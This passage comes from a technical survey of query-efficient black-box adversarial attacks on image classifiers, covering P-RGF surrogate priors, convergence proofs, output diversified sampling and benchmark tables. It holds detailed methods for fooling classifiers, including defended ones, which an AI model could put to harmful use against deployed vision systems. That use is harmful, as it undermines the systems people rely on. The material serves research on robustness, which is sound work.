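RIBA's clear win over Square Attack is on CIFAR-10, but Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the same model and ran Square Attack with its published settings. On Inception-v3, RIBA was behind overall but ahead on the hardest 5% of images, where it averaged 2,069 queries against Square Attack's 2,779. The choice of loss also matters. Removing the logarithms from the reward raised RIBA's average on CIFAR-10 from 107 queries to 579, a much larger difference than the one between the two attacks.

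Krone and colleagues think that the striped start, designed for convolutional networks, works poorly on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Square Attack's results support this. Its median more than tripled from Inception-v3 to the transformer while its average fell slightly, as one would expect if the stripes stopped solving the easy images and the search with squares worked as well as before. Running Square Attack on the transformer with a random start would settle the question, but the paper does not include this test.

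## How can another model's gradient steer the estimate?

General regularities of images give little information about the particular image under attack. An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its gradient at that image without querying the target, which gives the estimate a specific starting direction. Below, v is this surrogate gradient scaled to length one, and α is its cosine similarity with the target's true gradient. If the cosine is negative, the attacker can use −v, so α is never below zero.

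A pure transfer attack follows v even where the target's loss stops rising. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues proposed prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), which tilts RGF's random directions towards v. The attacker queries the target to decide how far to tilt them.

### An error measure that ignores length

PGD rescales the gradient estimate before every step, so only its direction matters. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure the error of an estimate ĝ after giving it the best possible length:

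Err(ĝ) = min over b ≥ 0 of 𝔼‖∇L − bĝ‖².

The average 𝔼 runs over the random directions. The expression is quadratic in b, and its minimum is

Err(ĝ) = ‖∇L‖² − (∇L · 𝔼[ĝ])² / 𝔼‖ĝ‖².

For very small σ, each direction u contributes the vector (u · ∇L)u to the estimate. The average of this vector is C∇L, where C = 𝔼[uuᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the directions. Its average squared length is ∇LᵀC∇L, because u has length one. Averaging q independent contributions gives

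𝔼‖ĝ‖² = (1 − 1/q)·∇LᵀC²∇L + (1/q)·∇LᵀC∇L.

Now let g be the true gradient scaled to length one. The error is ‖∇L‖²·(1 − Q), with

Q = (gᵀCg)² / [(1 − 1/q)·gᵀC²g + (1/q)·gᵀCg].

Q acts as the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. Uniform directions have C = I/D, which gives Q = q/(D + q − 1) for plain RGF. The distribution of directions affects Q only through C, so designing a better estimator means choosing a better C.

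The directions' average squared component along any unit vector a is aᵀCa. These averages add up to 1 over any D perpendicular axes, so increasing the average along one axis reduces the total along the others.

### Tilting the random directions

Cheng and colleagues give v its own weight λ, between 0 and 1, and spread the rest evenly, since the attacker knows nothing about the other axes:

C = λvvᵀ + (1 − λ)/(D − 1)·(I − vvᵀ).

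Setting λ = 1/D gives plain RGF, and setting λ = 1 makes every direction either v or −v. Directions with this covariance are easy to sample.

1. Draw a random vector ξ, equally likely to point anywhere.
2. Subtract its component along v and scale the remainder to length one. Call the result r.
3. Use u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·r.

Since r is perpendicular to v, u has length one. The average of r is zero, so the cross terms between v and r vanish from 𝔼[uuᵀ], leaving the C above.

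With this C, the attacker doesn't need to know g to compute Q, only its cosine with v:

gᵀCg = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1),

gᵀC²g = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)².

Maximising Q over λ gives three cases.

| Squared cosine of the surrogate | Best weight λ* |
|---|---|
| α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2) | 0 |
| between the two limits | (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) |
| α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2) | 1 |

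In the first case the surrogate gradient is worse than a random direction, so the attacker searches only at right angles to it. In the last case the attacker uses v itself as the estimate and saves the q queries. Between the limits, λ* rises with α. It falls as q grows, because more queries reduce the need for a prior.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, D = 150,528, and with q = 50 the upper limit on α² is 99/150,626. The attacker should therefore rely on the surrogate alone once α exceeds about 0.026. This threshold is very low, since two vectors with this cosine are 88.5 degrees apart, but it is still about √2 times the cosine of 0.018 that 50 random directions reach. At α = 0.01, λ* is about 0.011.

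The formula maximises the quality of a single estimate and ignores how many queries it takes. At α = 0.02, the best mixture has a cosine of 0.022, barely more than the surrogate gives without sampling. Sampling can still help over many steps, because repeated steps along nearly the same v repeat the same error, whereas the errors of fresh random directions partly cancel.

### Measuring how good the surrogate is

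The attacker does not know α and has to estimate it from

α = (v · ∇L) / ‖∇L‖.

One finite difference along v gives the numerator. For the denominator, Cheng and colleagues draw S random unit vectors w₁, …, w_S and measure the slope along each. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖∇L‖²/D, so

‖∇L‖ ≈ √[(D/S) · Σₛ ((L(x + σwₛ) − L(x))/σ)²].

The gradient's length is much easier to estimate than its direction because it is a single number. In high dimensions, the slopes along random directions are close to normally distributed, so S = 10 gives a typical relative error of about 22%, almost regardless of D. Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly.

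Tracking α therefore takes few queries. A step that uses the surrogate alone takes about 3: one at the current image, one along v, and on average one for the length. A step that also samples 50 directions takes about 53.

### Projection makes better use of the same queries

Tilted directions share a component along v, so each of the q queries partly remeasures the same slope. Perpendicular directions avoid this duplication. In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) build on an earlier result to show that, once the attacker has measured the slopes along a set of directions, the best estimate is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. This is also the least-squares estimate from the discussion of NES. A plain average nearly matches it for uniform random directions but is worse when the directions all lean towards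 v.

To use the prior, the attacker measures the slope along v and along q − 1 random directions that are perpendicular to v and to each other. The estimate is

ĝ = (v · ∇L)v + Σᵢ (uᵢ · ∇L)uᵢ.

Its squared cosine with the gradient is the sum of the squared cosines of the q directions. The surrogate contributes α². The rest of the gradient has squared length 1 − α² and is equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining D − 1 dimensions, so the expected squared cosine is

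α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(D − 1).

This estimator has no λ to set. The measured slopes determine how much weight v gets, and the attacker needs α only to decide when to skip the sampling. The table compares the two methods for D = 150,528 and q = 50. Its cosines are the square root of Q for P-RGF and the square root of the expected squared cosine for the projection.

| α | λ* | P-RGF cosine | Projection cosine |
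|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 |

The projection does better whenever the surrogate is about as informative as all the random directions combined. With a much better surrogate, the choice of estimator hardly matters, since at α = 0.1 the 49 random directions add only 0.002 to the cosine.

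### How many queries the surrogate saved

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as targets. The untargeted ℓ2 attacks used the same settings as the RGF tests described earlier, with q = 50 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives average queries over successful attacks, including those used to estimate α. "Tiles" means that the random directions also come from a coarse grid, the data-dependent prior of Ilyas and colleagues.

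| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| RGF with tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF with tiles, λ = 0.5 | 1,047 | 634 | 552 |
| P-RGF with tiles, λ = 0.05 | 754 | 359 | 379 |
| P-RGF with tiles, λ* | 649 | 250 | 232 |

Success rates were between 96.5% and 100% throughout, so the low query averages were not simply the result of attacks failing on hard images. Without tiles, P-RGF with λ* cut the average number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. The reduction was largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same architecture family as the surrogate.

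The surrogate's advantage over the tiles varied widely across target models. On VGG-16, RGF with tiles needed 372 queries without any second model, only 41 more than P-RGF without tiles. The bandit attack with both of its priors averaged just 278 queries on this target, but it succeeded on only 94.9% of the images. On ResNet-50, the surrogate needed 265 queries and the tiles needed 429. Combining the surrogate with the tiles took 12% to 24% fewer queries than the surrogate alone across all three targets.

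An attacker who fixes the weight λ can easily waste a good prior. With tiles, λ = 0.5 was worse on every target than leaving the surrogate out. A large fixed weight is risky because α can fall. If α is 0.01, the formula for Q gives a cosine of about 0.011 for λ = 0.5 without tiles, compared with 0.018 for plain RGF. A small fixed weight fails when α is larger. At α = 0.1, λ = 0.05 reaches a cosine of only 0.086 after 50 queries, although v alone would give 0.1.

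Cheng and colleagues computed the true gradient at each step of an attack on Inception-v3 and found that its cosine similarity with the surrogate gradient fell as the attack went on. The average λ* fell too, while the P-RGF estimate stayed closer to the true gradient than the surrogate gradient did. The paper does not explain why the similarity fell, but a likely reason is that the early steps exploit what the two models have in common, so later steps depend more on features specific to the target. Averaged over the attack, λ* gave an estimate with a higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than any fixed λ did, even though the attacker computed λ* from an estimated α.

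Better gradient estimates account for only part of the reduction in queries. The follow-up paper *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports median query counts on ResNet-50 of 510 for RGF, 306 for λ = 0.05 and 132 for λ*. An RGF step uses 51 queries, so the first two medians correspond to 10 and 6 steps, which means that tilting the directions by a fixed amount reduced the median by four steps. The further drop to 132 comes from adapting λ, which also lets the attacker skip the 50 sampled queries when the surrogate is good enough.

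*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, lists P-RGF among the score-based attacks and describes this group as needing no knowledge of the target's dataset. That description does not fit P-RGF well, because its query savings depend on having a model for a similar task. In these experiments, the surrogate and all three targets were ImageNet classifiers.

### Combining the surrogate with tiles

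To use both priors, Cheng and colleagues replace the evenly spread part of C by an even spread over the coarse grid. If v₁, …, v_d are perpendicular unit vectors that span the grid's subspace, then

C = λvvᵀ + ((1 − λ)/d)·Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

The attacks used a grid of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, so d = 7,500. The best λ also depends on A², the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace, which the attacker estimates with a few more queries. The sampling rule is the same, except that the attacker draws ξ from the subspace. The covariance is only approximately the one above, because v is not perpendicular to the subspace.

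The attacker can now rely on the surrogate alone only if α² ≥ A²(2q − 1)/d, which requires a better surrogate than before. If the subspace holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, α must be at least 0.057 instead of 0.026. As a result, the attacker spends queries on the 50 random directions more often, and when the surrogate is strong, these extra queries can outweigh the benefit of the tiles.

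### Attacks on defended models

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defences that process the image before classification: JPEG compression, random transformation, and a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The first two defences used Inception-v3 as the classifier. For these attacks they used a smoothed version of the surrogate gradient, which earlier work had found more effective against defences. The table gives success rates under the same ℓ2 budget.

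| Defence | RGF | P-RGF | RGF with tiles | P-RGF with tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.5% | 61.4% | 70.4% | 81.1% |
| Randomisation | 19.5% | 60.4% | 54.9% | 82.3% |
| Denoiser | 50.3% | 51.4% | 83.7% | 89.6% |

The surrogate helped most against randomisation, where it tripled the success rate of RGF. Random transformations add noise to every finite difference but not to the surrogate gradient, which the attacker computes without querying the defended model. Against the denoiser, the surrogate alone added about one percentage point and the tiles added 33. This may be because the denoiser and the JPEG step both remove fine-grained noise, including most of a small random probe, while coarse blocks pass through.

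Even the best combination needed an average of 1,784 to 2,120 queries for its successes, compared with 649 on undefended Inception-v3.

### Averaging, and more than one surrogate

The 2019 paper describes another way to combine the two sources of information in an appendix, and Dong and colleagues developed it into a full attack. The attacker computes an ordinary RGF estimate, scales it to length one, and averages it with v:

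ĝ = μv + (1 − μ)·ĝ_RGF.

If β is the expected cosine of the RGF estimate with the gradient, about √(q/(D + q − 1)), the best weight is

μ* = α(1 − β²) / [α(1 − β²) + (1 − α²)β].

For small cosines, μ* is close to α/(α + β), so each estimate's weight is roughly proportional to its quality. Because μ* never reaches 1, Dong and colleagues skip the sampling once it passes √2/(√2 + 1), or about 0.586. This amounts to α ≥ √2·β, nearly the same threshold as in P-RGF.

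Averaging uses queries more efficiently than tilted sampling because its random directions don't share a component along v. At α = 0.01 with 50 random directions, the combined cosine is about 0.021, as with the projection. The gain was small on ImageNet, where averaging needed 735, 320 and 250 queries on the three targets and tilted sampling needed 745, 331 and 265. It was larger on CIFAR-10, where Dong and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 and a Wide ResNet as the surrogate. Against a ResNet-50, the mean query count was 460 for RGF, 268 for tilted sampling and 173 for averaging.

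Dong and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement by using several surrogates. They turn the surrogate gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, query the target once along each to measure the slope, and sum the vectors using the slopes as weights. Averaging the gradients would give a poor surrogate as much weight as a good one. The weighted sum v is the projection of the target's gradient onto the space that the surrogate gradients span, so no other combination of them has a higher cosine with the target's gradient. P-RGF then proceeds as before.

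The next table gives average queries on ImageNet for P-RGF with tilted sampling and no tiles.

| Surrogates | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Inception-v4 | 673 | 350 | 386 |
| Both, equal average | 592 | 290 | 282 |
| Both, projection | 348 | 163 | 151 |
| Both and Inception-ResNet-v2, projection | 198 | 93 | 103 |

Used alone, each surrogate did better than the other against the target from its own family. On ResNet-50, an equal average of the two was slightly worse than ResNet-152 alone, whereas projection cut the number of queries by 43%.

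With three surrogates, the median was 50 queries on Inception-v3 and 40 on each of the other two targets. A single estimate from 50 random directions takes at least 51 queries, so at least half of these attacks must have succeeded without making such an estimate. They followed the surrogate gradients at every step and used queries only to weight those gradients, measure α and check for success. At these query counts, P-RGF behaves much like a transfer attack that can use queries to adjust its direction.

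Tiles made the attack worse in these experiments. With three surrogates, they raised the average number of queries on Inception-v3 from 198 to 296. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the higher limit on α, which makes the attacker use queries on random directions that a strong surrogate makes unnecessary.

### Guided evolutionary strategies and Subspace Attack

The idea of stretching a random search along approximate gradients also arose outside adversarial attacks. Guided evolutionary strategies, which Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues published in 2019, address problems where the true gradient is unavailable or expensive but a related one is cheap, as when a long computation has to be cut short. Cheng and colleagues call this work similar but independent of theirs. The method draws Gaussian directions with a covariance proportional to

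(a/D)·I + ((1 − a)/k)·UUᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span k surrogate gradients, and a sets how much of the search is unguided. With a single surrogate gradient, this is the covariance of P-RGF with λ = 1 − a + a/D. As in NES, each direction costs two queries.

Subspace Attack, also from 2019, relies more heavily on the surrogates. It keeps the bandit attack's running estimate of the gradient but corrects it along directions taken from the gradients of several surrogates, instead of directions drawn at random from the whole space. Random changes to the surrogates, such as switching off some of their units, add variety to these directions. Each query then tests a direction that is likely to matter, but the search may miss parts of the target's gradient that no surrogate captures. Cheng, Wu and Zhu point out that a search confined to a subspace may be unable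 to reach the optimum. P-RGF avoids this problem because it can always fall back on random directions from the full space.

Subspace Attack can use reference models trained on a small dataset that shares no images with the target's training set. The attacker therefore doesn't need the target's training data, but still needs labelled images for the same task.

### What the convergence theory proves

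The formulas so far concern a single estimate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu studied how the quality of the estimates affects the progress of a whole search. They minimise a function f, which in an attack would be −L, and assume that f is convex, that the search has no perturbation budget, and that each query returns an exact slope. They also assume that f is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes between any two points by at most K times the distance between them.

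At each step, the attacker turns the estimate into a unit vector w and moves to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (1/K̂)·(w · ∇f(xₜ))·w,

where K̂ is an upper bound on K. A larger K̂ means smaller steps. With K̂ = K, each step lowers f by at least the squared cosine between w and the gradient, times ‖∇f‖²/(2K). If the expected squared cosine is at least c at every step, the expected distance of f from its minimum after T steps is at most

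2KR² / (c·(T + 1)),

where R is the largest distance from the minimum to any point that is no worse than the start. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy is therefore inversely proportional to c. For plain RGF with perpendicular directions, c = q/D, so the total number of queries grows in proportion to D whatever the value of q.

With a prior and q random directions, the projection estimator has an expected squared cosine of α² + (1 − α²)q/(D − 1), which is never below q/D. The guarantee for plain RGF therefore holds even with a useless or misleading prior, though each step requires one extra query. A good prior can greatly improve the guarantee. If α stayed at 0.1 throughout a search in 150,528 dimensions, a step with 50 measured slopes would have 31 times the expected squared cosine of plain RGF, and the bound on the number of steps would fall by the same factor. The theory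 does not show that α stays high, and Cheng, Wu and Zhu say it is difficult to bound α for a general prior.

α² has a lower bound when the prior is the previous estimate, which needs no surrogate. The new α² is then at least (1 − K/K̂)² times the previous squared cosine. With the ideal step size, K̂ = K, this bound is zero, because a full step may leave nothing to gain along the old direction. With steps a tenth as long, at least 81% of the squared cosine carries over, and the attacker can improve the estimate over many steps. This makes up for the steps being too short. The paper proves that the search converges at the same rate as RGF with the ideal step size, up to a constant factor, even if its steps are shorter by a factor of up to about D/q. For q = 10 the constant is 5.2, which the paper describes as loose. A similar theorem gives exponential convergence for strongly convex functions,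 whose curvature stays above a positive constant.

The accelerated version, prior-guided accelerated random search (PARS), builds on a method by Nesterov and Spokoiny that maintains a second sequence of points as momentum. Its error bound falls with 1/T² instead of 1/T. The momentum sequence needs an estimate that equals the gradient on average, but the projection estimate is biased towards the prior. PARS therefore builds two estimates from the same measurements, the projection for the main step and an unbiased one for the momentum. Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that PARS converges at least as fast as the accelerated method without a prior. For α = 0.1 and the image size above, their formulas reduce the bound on the number of steps by a factor of about 5.5, compared with 31 for the simpler search. The proof requires a parameter that depends on the unknown α, which the practical version of PARS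 only approximates.

A biased copy of the true gradient, used as the prior, sped up both kinds of search in tests on artificial functions with 256 variables, including the non-convex Rosenbrock function. PARS also did better than a version of the accelerated method that simply replaced the usual estimate with the projection estimate, which supports using two separate estimates.

The theorems do not strictly apply to attacks, because neural network losses are not convex and an attacker has a perturbation budget. To see whether the predictions still held, Cheng, Wu and Zhu ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST digits with q = 20. They tested only the history prior, since the 2019 experiments had already covered surrogates. The table gives median queries, and a dash marks settings they did not report.

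| Step size | RGF | RGF with history | Accelerated | Accelerated with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 | 735 | 484 |
| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 | 1,386 | 550 |
| 0.05 | – | 704 | – | 726 |

Halving the step size doubled the median for RGF but raised it by only 18% with the history prior, much as the theory predicts. Acceleration made little difference once the attacker used the history. Cheng, Wu and Zhu suggest that the attacks succeed after too few steps for momentum to help, and that the guarantee of faster convergence does not cover non-convex losses.

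## How does varying a model's outputs yield better search directions?

P-RGF takes one direction from the surrogate, the gradient of the attack loss. But an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 class scores, each with its own gradient. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced output diversified sampling (ODS), which draws search directions from random mixtures of these gradients. Moving along an ODS direction changes the surrogate's outputs greatly, in a random way that doesn't depend on the attack loss, and the attacker hopes that it changes the target's outputs greatly too.

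### Why random noise barely moves the logits

The logits are the class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Write f(x) for the vector of a model's C logits. A small step δ changes the logit of class j by about ∇fⱼ · δ. If δ has length η and a random direction, the typical size of this change is

η·‖∇fⱼ‖ / √D.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, √D is 388, so random noise moves a logit about 1/388 as far as a step of the same length along that logit's gradient does.

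The C gradients form the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, and the change in the logits is Jδ. The weighted sums of the rows form the row space of J, which has at most C dimensions. To first order, any part of δ perpendicular to the row space leaves every logit unchanged. On average, a random step has only C/D of its squared length inside the row space, or 0.66% for 1,000 classes. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, make the same count for Inception-v3 and find that at least 267,203 of its 268,203 input dimensions have no first-order effect on the output.

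Tashiro and colleagues present this as a problem with deep nonlinear networks, in which varied inputs need not produce varied outputs. The count above shows that a linear classifier would have the same problem, because it has far more input dimensions than output dimensions.

By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss that depends only on the logits is a weighted sum of the rows, so it also lies in the target's row space. An attacker who knew this space could ignore the other 149,528 dimensions without losing any part of the gradient. ODS uses the surrogate's row space instead.

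### The ODS direction

The attacker draws a vector w of C weights, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and computes on the surrogate

u = ∇(w · f(x)) / ‖∇(w · f(x))‖ = Jᵀw / ‖Jᵀw‖.

The second form shows that u is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so it always lies in the surrogate's row space. Computing u takes one backward pass through the surrogate and no queries.

A small linear example can be worked by hand. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values and the surrogate has three classes, with logits that depend on only the first three values:

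f₁ = 2x₁ + x₂,  f₂ = 2x₂,  f₃ = x₃.

If the attacker draws w = (0.5, −0.5, 1), the weighted sum is x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃. Its gradient is (1, −0.5, 1, 0, …, 0), which has length 1.5, so

u = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3, 0, …, 0).

A step of length 1 along the ODS direction u changes the three logits by 1, −2/3 and 2/3, which moves the outputs a distance of 1.37. For a random step of the same length, the average squared distance is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by D, or 10/1,000, so the typical distance is 0.1. The ODS step moves the outputs about 14 times as far.

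Now let the target differ slightly from the surrogate, with logits

F₁ = x₁ + 2x₄,  F₂ = 2x₂,  F₃ = x₃.

If class 1 is correct and class 2 is the runner-up, the margin loss is F₂ − F₁, and its gradient is (−1, 2, 0, −2, 0, …, 0). The cosine of u with this gradient is −0.44, so an attacker who tries both signs gets 0.44 from −u. The surrogate's own gradient for the same loss is (−2, 1, 0, …, 0), with a cosine of 0.60. The weights w = (−0.4, 1, 0) give a better direction than either, along (−1, 2, 0, …, 0), with a cosine of 0.75. No direction in the row space has a higher cosine, because the surrogate's outputs do not depend on x₄.

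The surrogate gradient is therefore a good guess, but the row space may contain better directions, which the attacker might find by using random weights.

### When ODS directions beat random ones

SimBA can step either way along a direction, so its progress depends on the size of the cosine between the direction and the true gradient. The condition for tiles and low frequencies applies here too. If ODS directions were uniform in a row space of 1,000 dimensions that held a share s of the gradient's squared length, their average squared cosine with the gradient would be s/1,000, and they would beat random noise if

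s > 1,000/150,528 ≈ 0.0066.

The square root of this is 0.08, so the gradient's projection onto the row space needs to be only about 8% of the gradient's length to match noise. If it were 30%, the average squared cosine would be 13.5 times that of noise, and each step would make about 3.7 times as much progress.

Real ODS directions are not uniform in the row space. They favour the directions to which the surrogate's logits respond most strongly. The weights are independent and have equal variance, so the covariance of Jᵀw is proportional to JᵀJ. The average squared cosine of an ODS direction with the unit gradient g is then roughly

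‖Jg‖² / ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. For a random unit step, the average squared change in the surrogate's logits is ‖J‖²/D. ODS therefore beats noise when the surrogate's logits respond more strongly to a step along the target's gradient than to a random step of the same length.

This unevenness can help or harm the attacker. If a surrogate responds ten times as strongly to 100 directions of its row space as to the other 900, about 92% of the squared length of a typical ODS direction lies in the 100 strong directions. If the target's gradient also lies among the strong directions, the average squared cosine is s/109 instead of s/1,000, and the threshold falls from 8% to 2.7%. If the gradient lies among the weak ones, the average squared cosine is s/10,900 and the threshold rises to 27%. Similar models probably have similar strong directions, which would favour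 ODS.

ODS also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the row space of the model's Jacobian has at most two dimensions, and only the difference between the two logits affects the predicted class, so random weights add little to the surrogate gradient.

### Does the variety carry over to the target?

Tashiro and colleagues tested whether directions that vary the surrogate's outputs also vary the target's, using VGG19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they drew ten perturbations with ODS and ten from Gaussian noise, all scaled to the same length. The mean pairwise distance between the target's outputs was 0.79 for ODS and 0.07 for noise.

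Squaring the ratio of these distances shows that the squared slope of the target's logits is on average about 110 to 150 times as large along an ODS direction as along a random one, allowing for rounding in the two figures. An attack may gain less than this, because its loss depends on particular logits, and part of the movement may shift all the logits together without changing their order.

Surrogates with random weights produced no such variety. The effect therefore comes from what the surrogate has learned, and reducing the search to 1,000 dimensions isn't enough by itself. The condition on s predicts this, since a random 1,000-dimensional subspace holds on average 1,000/D of the gradient's squared length, which is the break-even value.

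### SimBA with ODS directions

SimBA-ODS tests each direction with both signs, as SimBA does, but replaces SimBA's fixed set of perpendicular directions with ODS directions. In each round, the attacker picks one surrogate at random, draws w, and computes a new ODS direction at the current image.

The Jacobian changes as the attack alters the image, so the total change can extend beyond a single 1,000-dimensional subspace. But successive directions are no longer exactly perpendicular, so SimBA's limit on the length of the total change does not apply.

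Tashiro and colleagues compared this attack with SimBA-DCT, the version that searches among cosine waves, on 300 ImageNet images. The target was ResNet-50, the step size was 0.2, and the surrogates were VGG19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogates, averaged 909 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,114 for targeted ones. The attack with all four surrogates averaged 242 and 3,503.

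The paper describes the reduction as a factor "between 2 and 3" in both settings, but the figures in its table give 3.8 for untargeted attacks and 2.0 for targeted ones. When VGG19 was the target and ResNet-50 replaced it among the surrogates, the factors were 3.5 and 2.3.

SimBA-DCT is a stronger baseline than random noise. Guo and colleagues start it with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, and found that adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of these directions, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions. If they take this eighth along each axis, the search begins in 2,352 dimensions. By the same reasoning as before, uniform directions in a 1,000-dimensional row space beat these low-frequency directions only if the row space holds at least 43% as much of the gradient's squared length as the low frequencies do. The factors of 3.8 and 2.0 therefore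 measure what a surrogate adds to a search that already uses the smoothness of images.

SimBA-ODS also made smaller changes to the images, reducing their median ℓ2 length from 2.95 to 1.40 in untargeted attacks and from 7.00 to 3.55 in targeted ones. In the untargeted case, fewer steps probably explain both the shorter length and the lower query count. The total length of nearly perpendicular, fixed-size steps grows with the square root of their number, so a change 2.1 times shorter corresponds to about 4.4 times fewer steps, close to the 3.8-fold drop in queries. The targeted figures fit less well, possibly because the query counts are averages, which a few hard images can dominate, while the lengths are medians.

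The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal, as the next table shows for the same target.

| Surrogates | Average queries, untargeted | Average queries, targeted | Success, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SimBA-DCT) | 909 | 7,114 | 97.0% |
| VGG19 | 660 | 9,769 | 88.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 475 | 6,539 | 95.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 342 | 5,282 | 96.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 274 | 5,115 | 95.3% |
| VGG19 and MobileNetV2 | 374 | 4,696 | 96.3% |
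| ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | 223 | 3,381 | 98.0% |
| All four | 242 | 3,503 | 98.3% |

ResNet-34, from the target's own family, was the best single surrogate. With VGG19 alone, targeted attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often than with SimBA-DCT. Each pair of surrogates did better than either member alone. Picking a surrogate at random only averages the quality of the individual directions, so the extra gain probably comes from coverage, since one model's row space can contain parts of the target's gradient that the other's lacks. Adding the two weaker surrogates to the two stronger ones slightly raised the number of queries, so coverage did not make up for the poorer directions.

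A surrogate can also make the attack worse if it was trained differently from the target. Against a ResNeXt-101 trained to resist attacks, SimBA-DCT, which works without a surrogate, averaged 2,824 queries with 89.0% success. Using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate raised the average to 4,337 and lowered success to 80.0%, while using a ResNet-152 that had also been trained to resist attacks lowered the average to 1,066 and raised success to 98.0%. Using both surrogates took 1,304 queries on average, so one suitable model was enough to improve on SimBA-DCT even though half of the directions came from an unsuitable one.

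### RGF with ODS directions

ODS-RGF makes the same replacement in random gradient-free estimation. At each step, the attacker computes q ODS directions on the surrogate and uses them in the RGF formula in place of random ones, so an estimate still takes q + 1 queries. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues, which gives the quality of an estimate for any covariance of the directions, applies here too. If the directions were uniform in a row space of C dimensions, the squared cosine of the estimate with the gradient would be about

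s·q / (C + q − 1).

This is the formula for plain RGF with D replaced by C and the result multiplied by s. If the gradient's projection onto the row space has 30% of the gradient's length, s is 0.09, and ten directions give a cosine of 0.030. Plain RGF reaches 0.008 with ten queries.

Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS-RGF with RGF and P-RGF on ResNet-50. The two guided attacks, ODS-RGF and P-RGF, used a single surrogate model. Tashiro and colleagues used ten directions per gradient estimate and ℓ2 steps of 0.5, whereas Cheng and colleagues had used 50 directions and steps of 2. The table gives the average number of queries. Success rates were at least 97% except in targeted ℓ∞ attacks, for which the table shows them in brackets.

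| Attack | Surrogate | Untargeted, ℓ2 | Targeted, ℓ2 | Untargeted, ℓ∞ | Targeted, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | none | 633 | 3,141 | 520 | 2,971 (25.0%) |
| P-RGF | ResNet-34 | 211 | 2,296 | 88 | 2,123 (65.3%) |
| ODS-RGF | ResNet-34 | 133 | 1,043 | 74 | 985 (92.0%) |
| P-RGF | VGG19 | 467 | 3,130 | 337 | 2,990 (29.0%) |
| ODS-RGF | VGG19 | 294 | 2,274 | 256 | 2,116 (45.7%) |

ODS-RGF had the best result in every column. In untargeted ℓ2 attacks with ResNet-34, it needed 37% fewer queries than P-RGF and 79% fewer than RGF. Its lead was widest in targeted attacks. With VGG19 as the surrogate, P-RGF needed almost as many queries as RGF in targeted ℓ2 attacks, while ODS-RGF needed 28% fewer than RGF.

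The saving over RGF is much smaller than the factor of 110 to 150 from the diversity test, mostly because the step length was fixed. The median RGF attack used only 3.07 of the 12.3 budget, so the budget rarely limited the search. The number of steps mattered instead, and progress per fixed-length step grows with the cosine, not its square. A factor of 110 to 150 in the squared cosine would therefore divide the number of steps by 10 to 12 at best, and the actual reduction was 4.8-fold. Longer steps would have used more of the budget and needed fewer queries.

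Tashiro and colleagues take the lower query counts as a sign that ODS-RGF estimates the gradient more precisely than P-RGF. This evidence is indirect, because query counts also depend on the step length and the number of directions. When Lord and colleagues retested the attacks, most of ODS-RGF's lead came from the attacks' different default settings. The formula also gives some reason for doubt, because with s at 0.09, ten uniform ODS directions only match a surrogate gradient whose cosine is 0.03.

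### Comparison with Square Attack

Square Attack was the strongest attack without a surrogate in 2020. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with ODS attacks that used all four surrogates on ResNet-50, under an ℓ2 budget of 5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets where it is below 99%.

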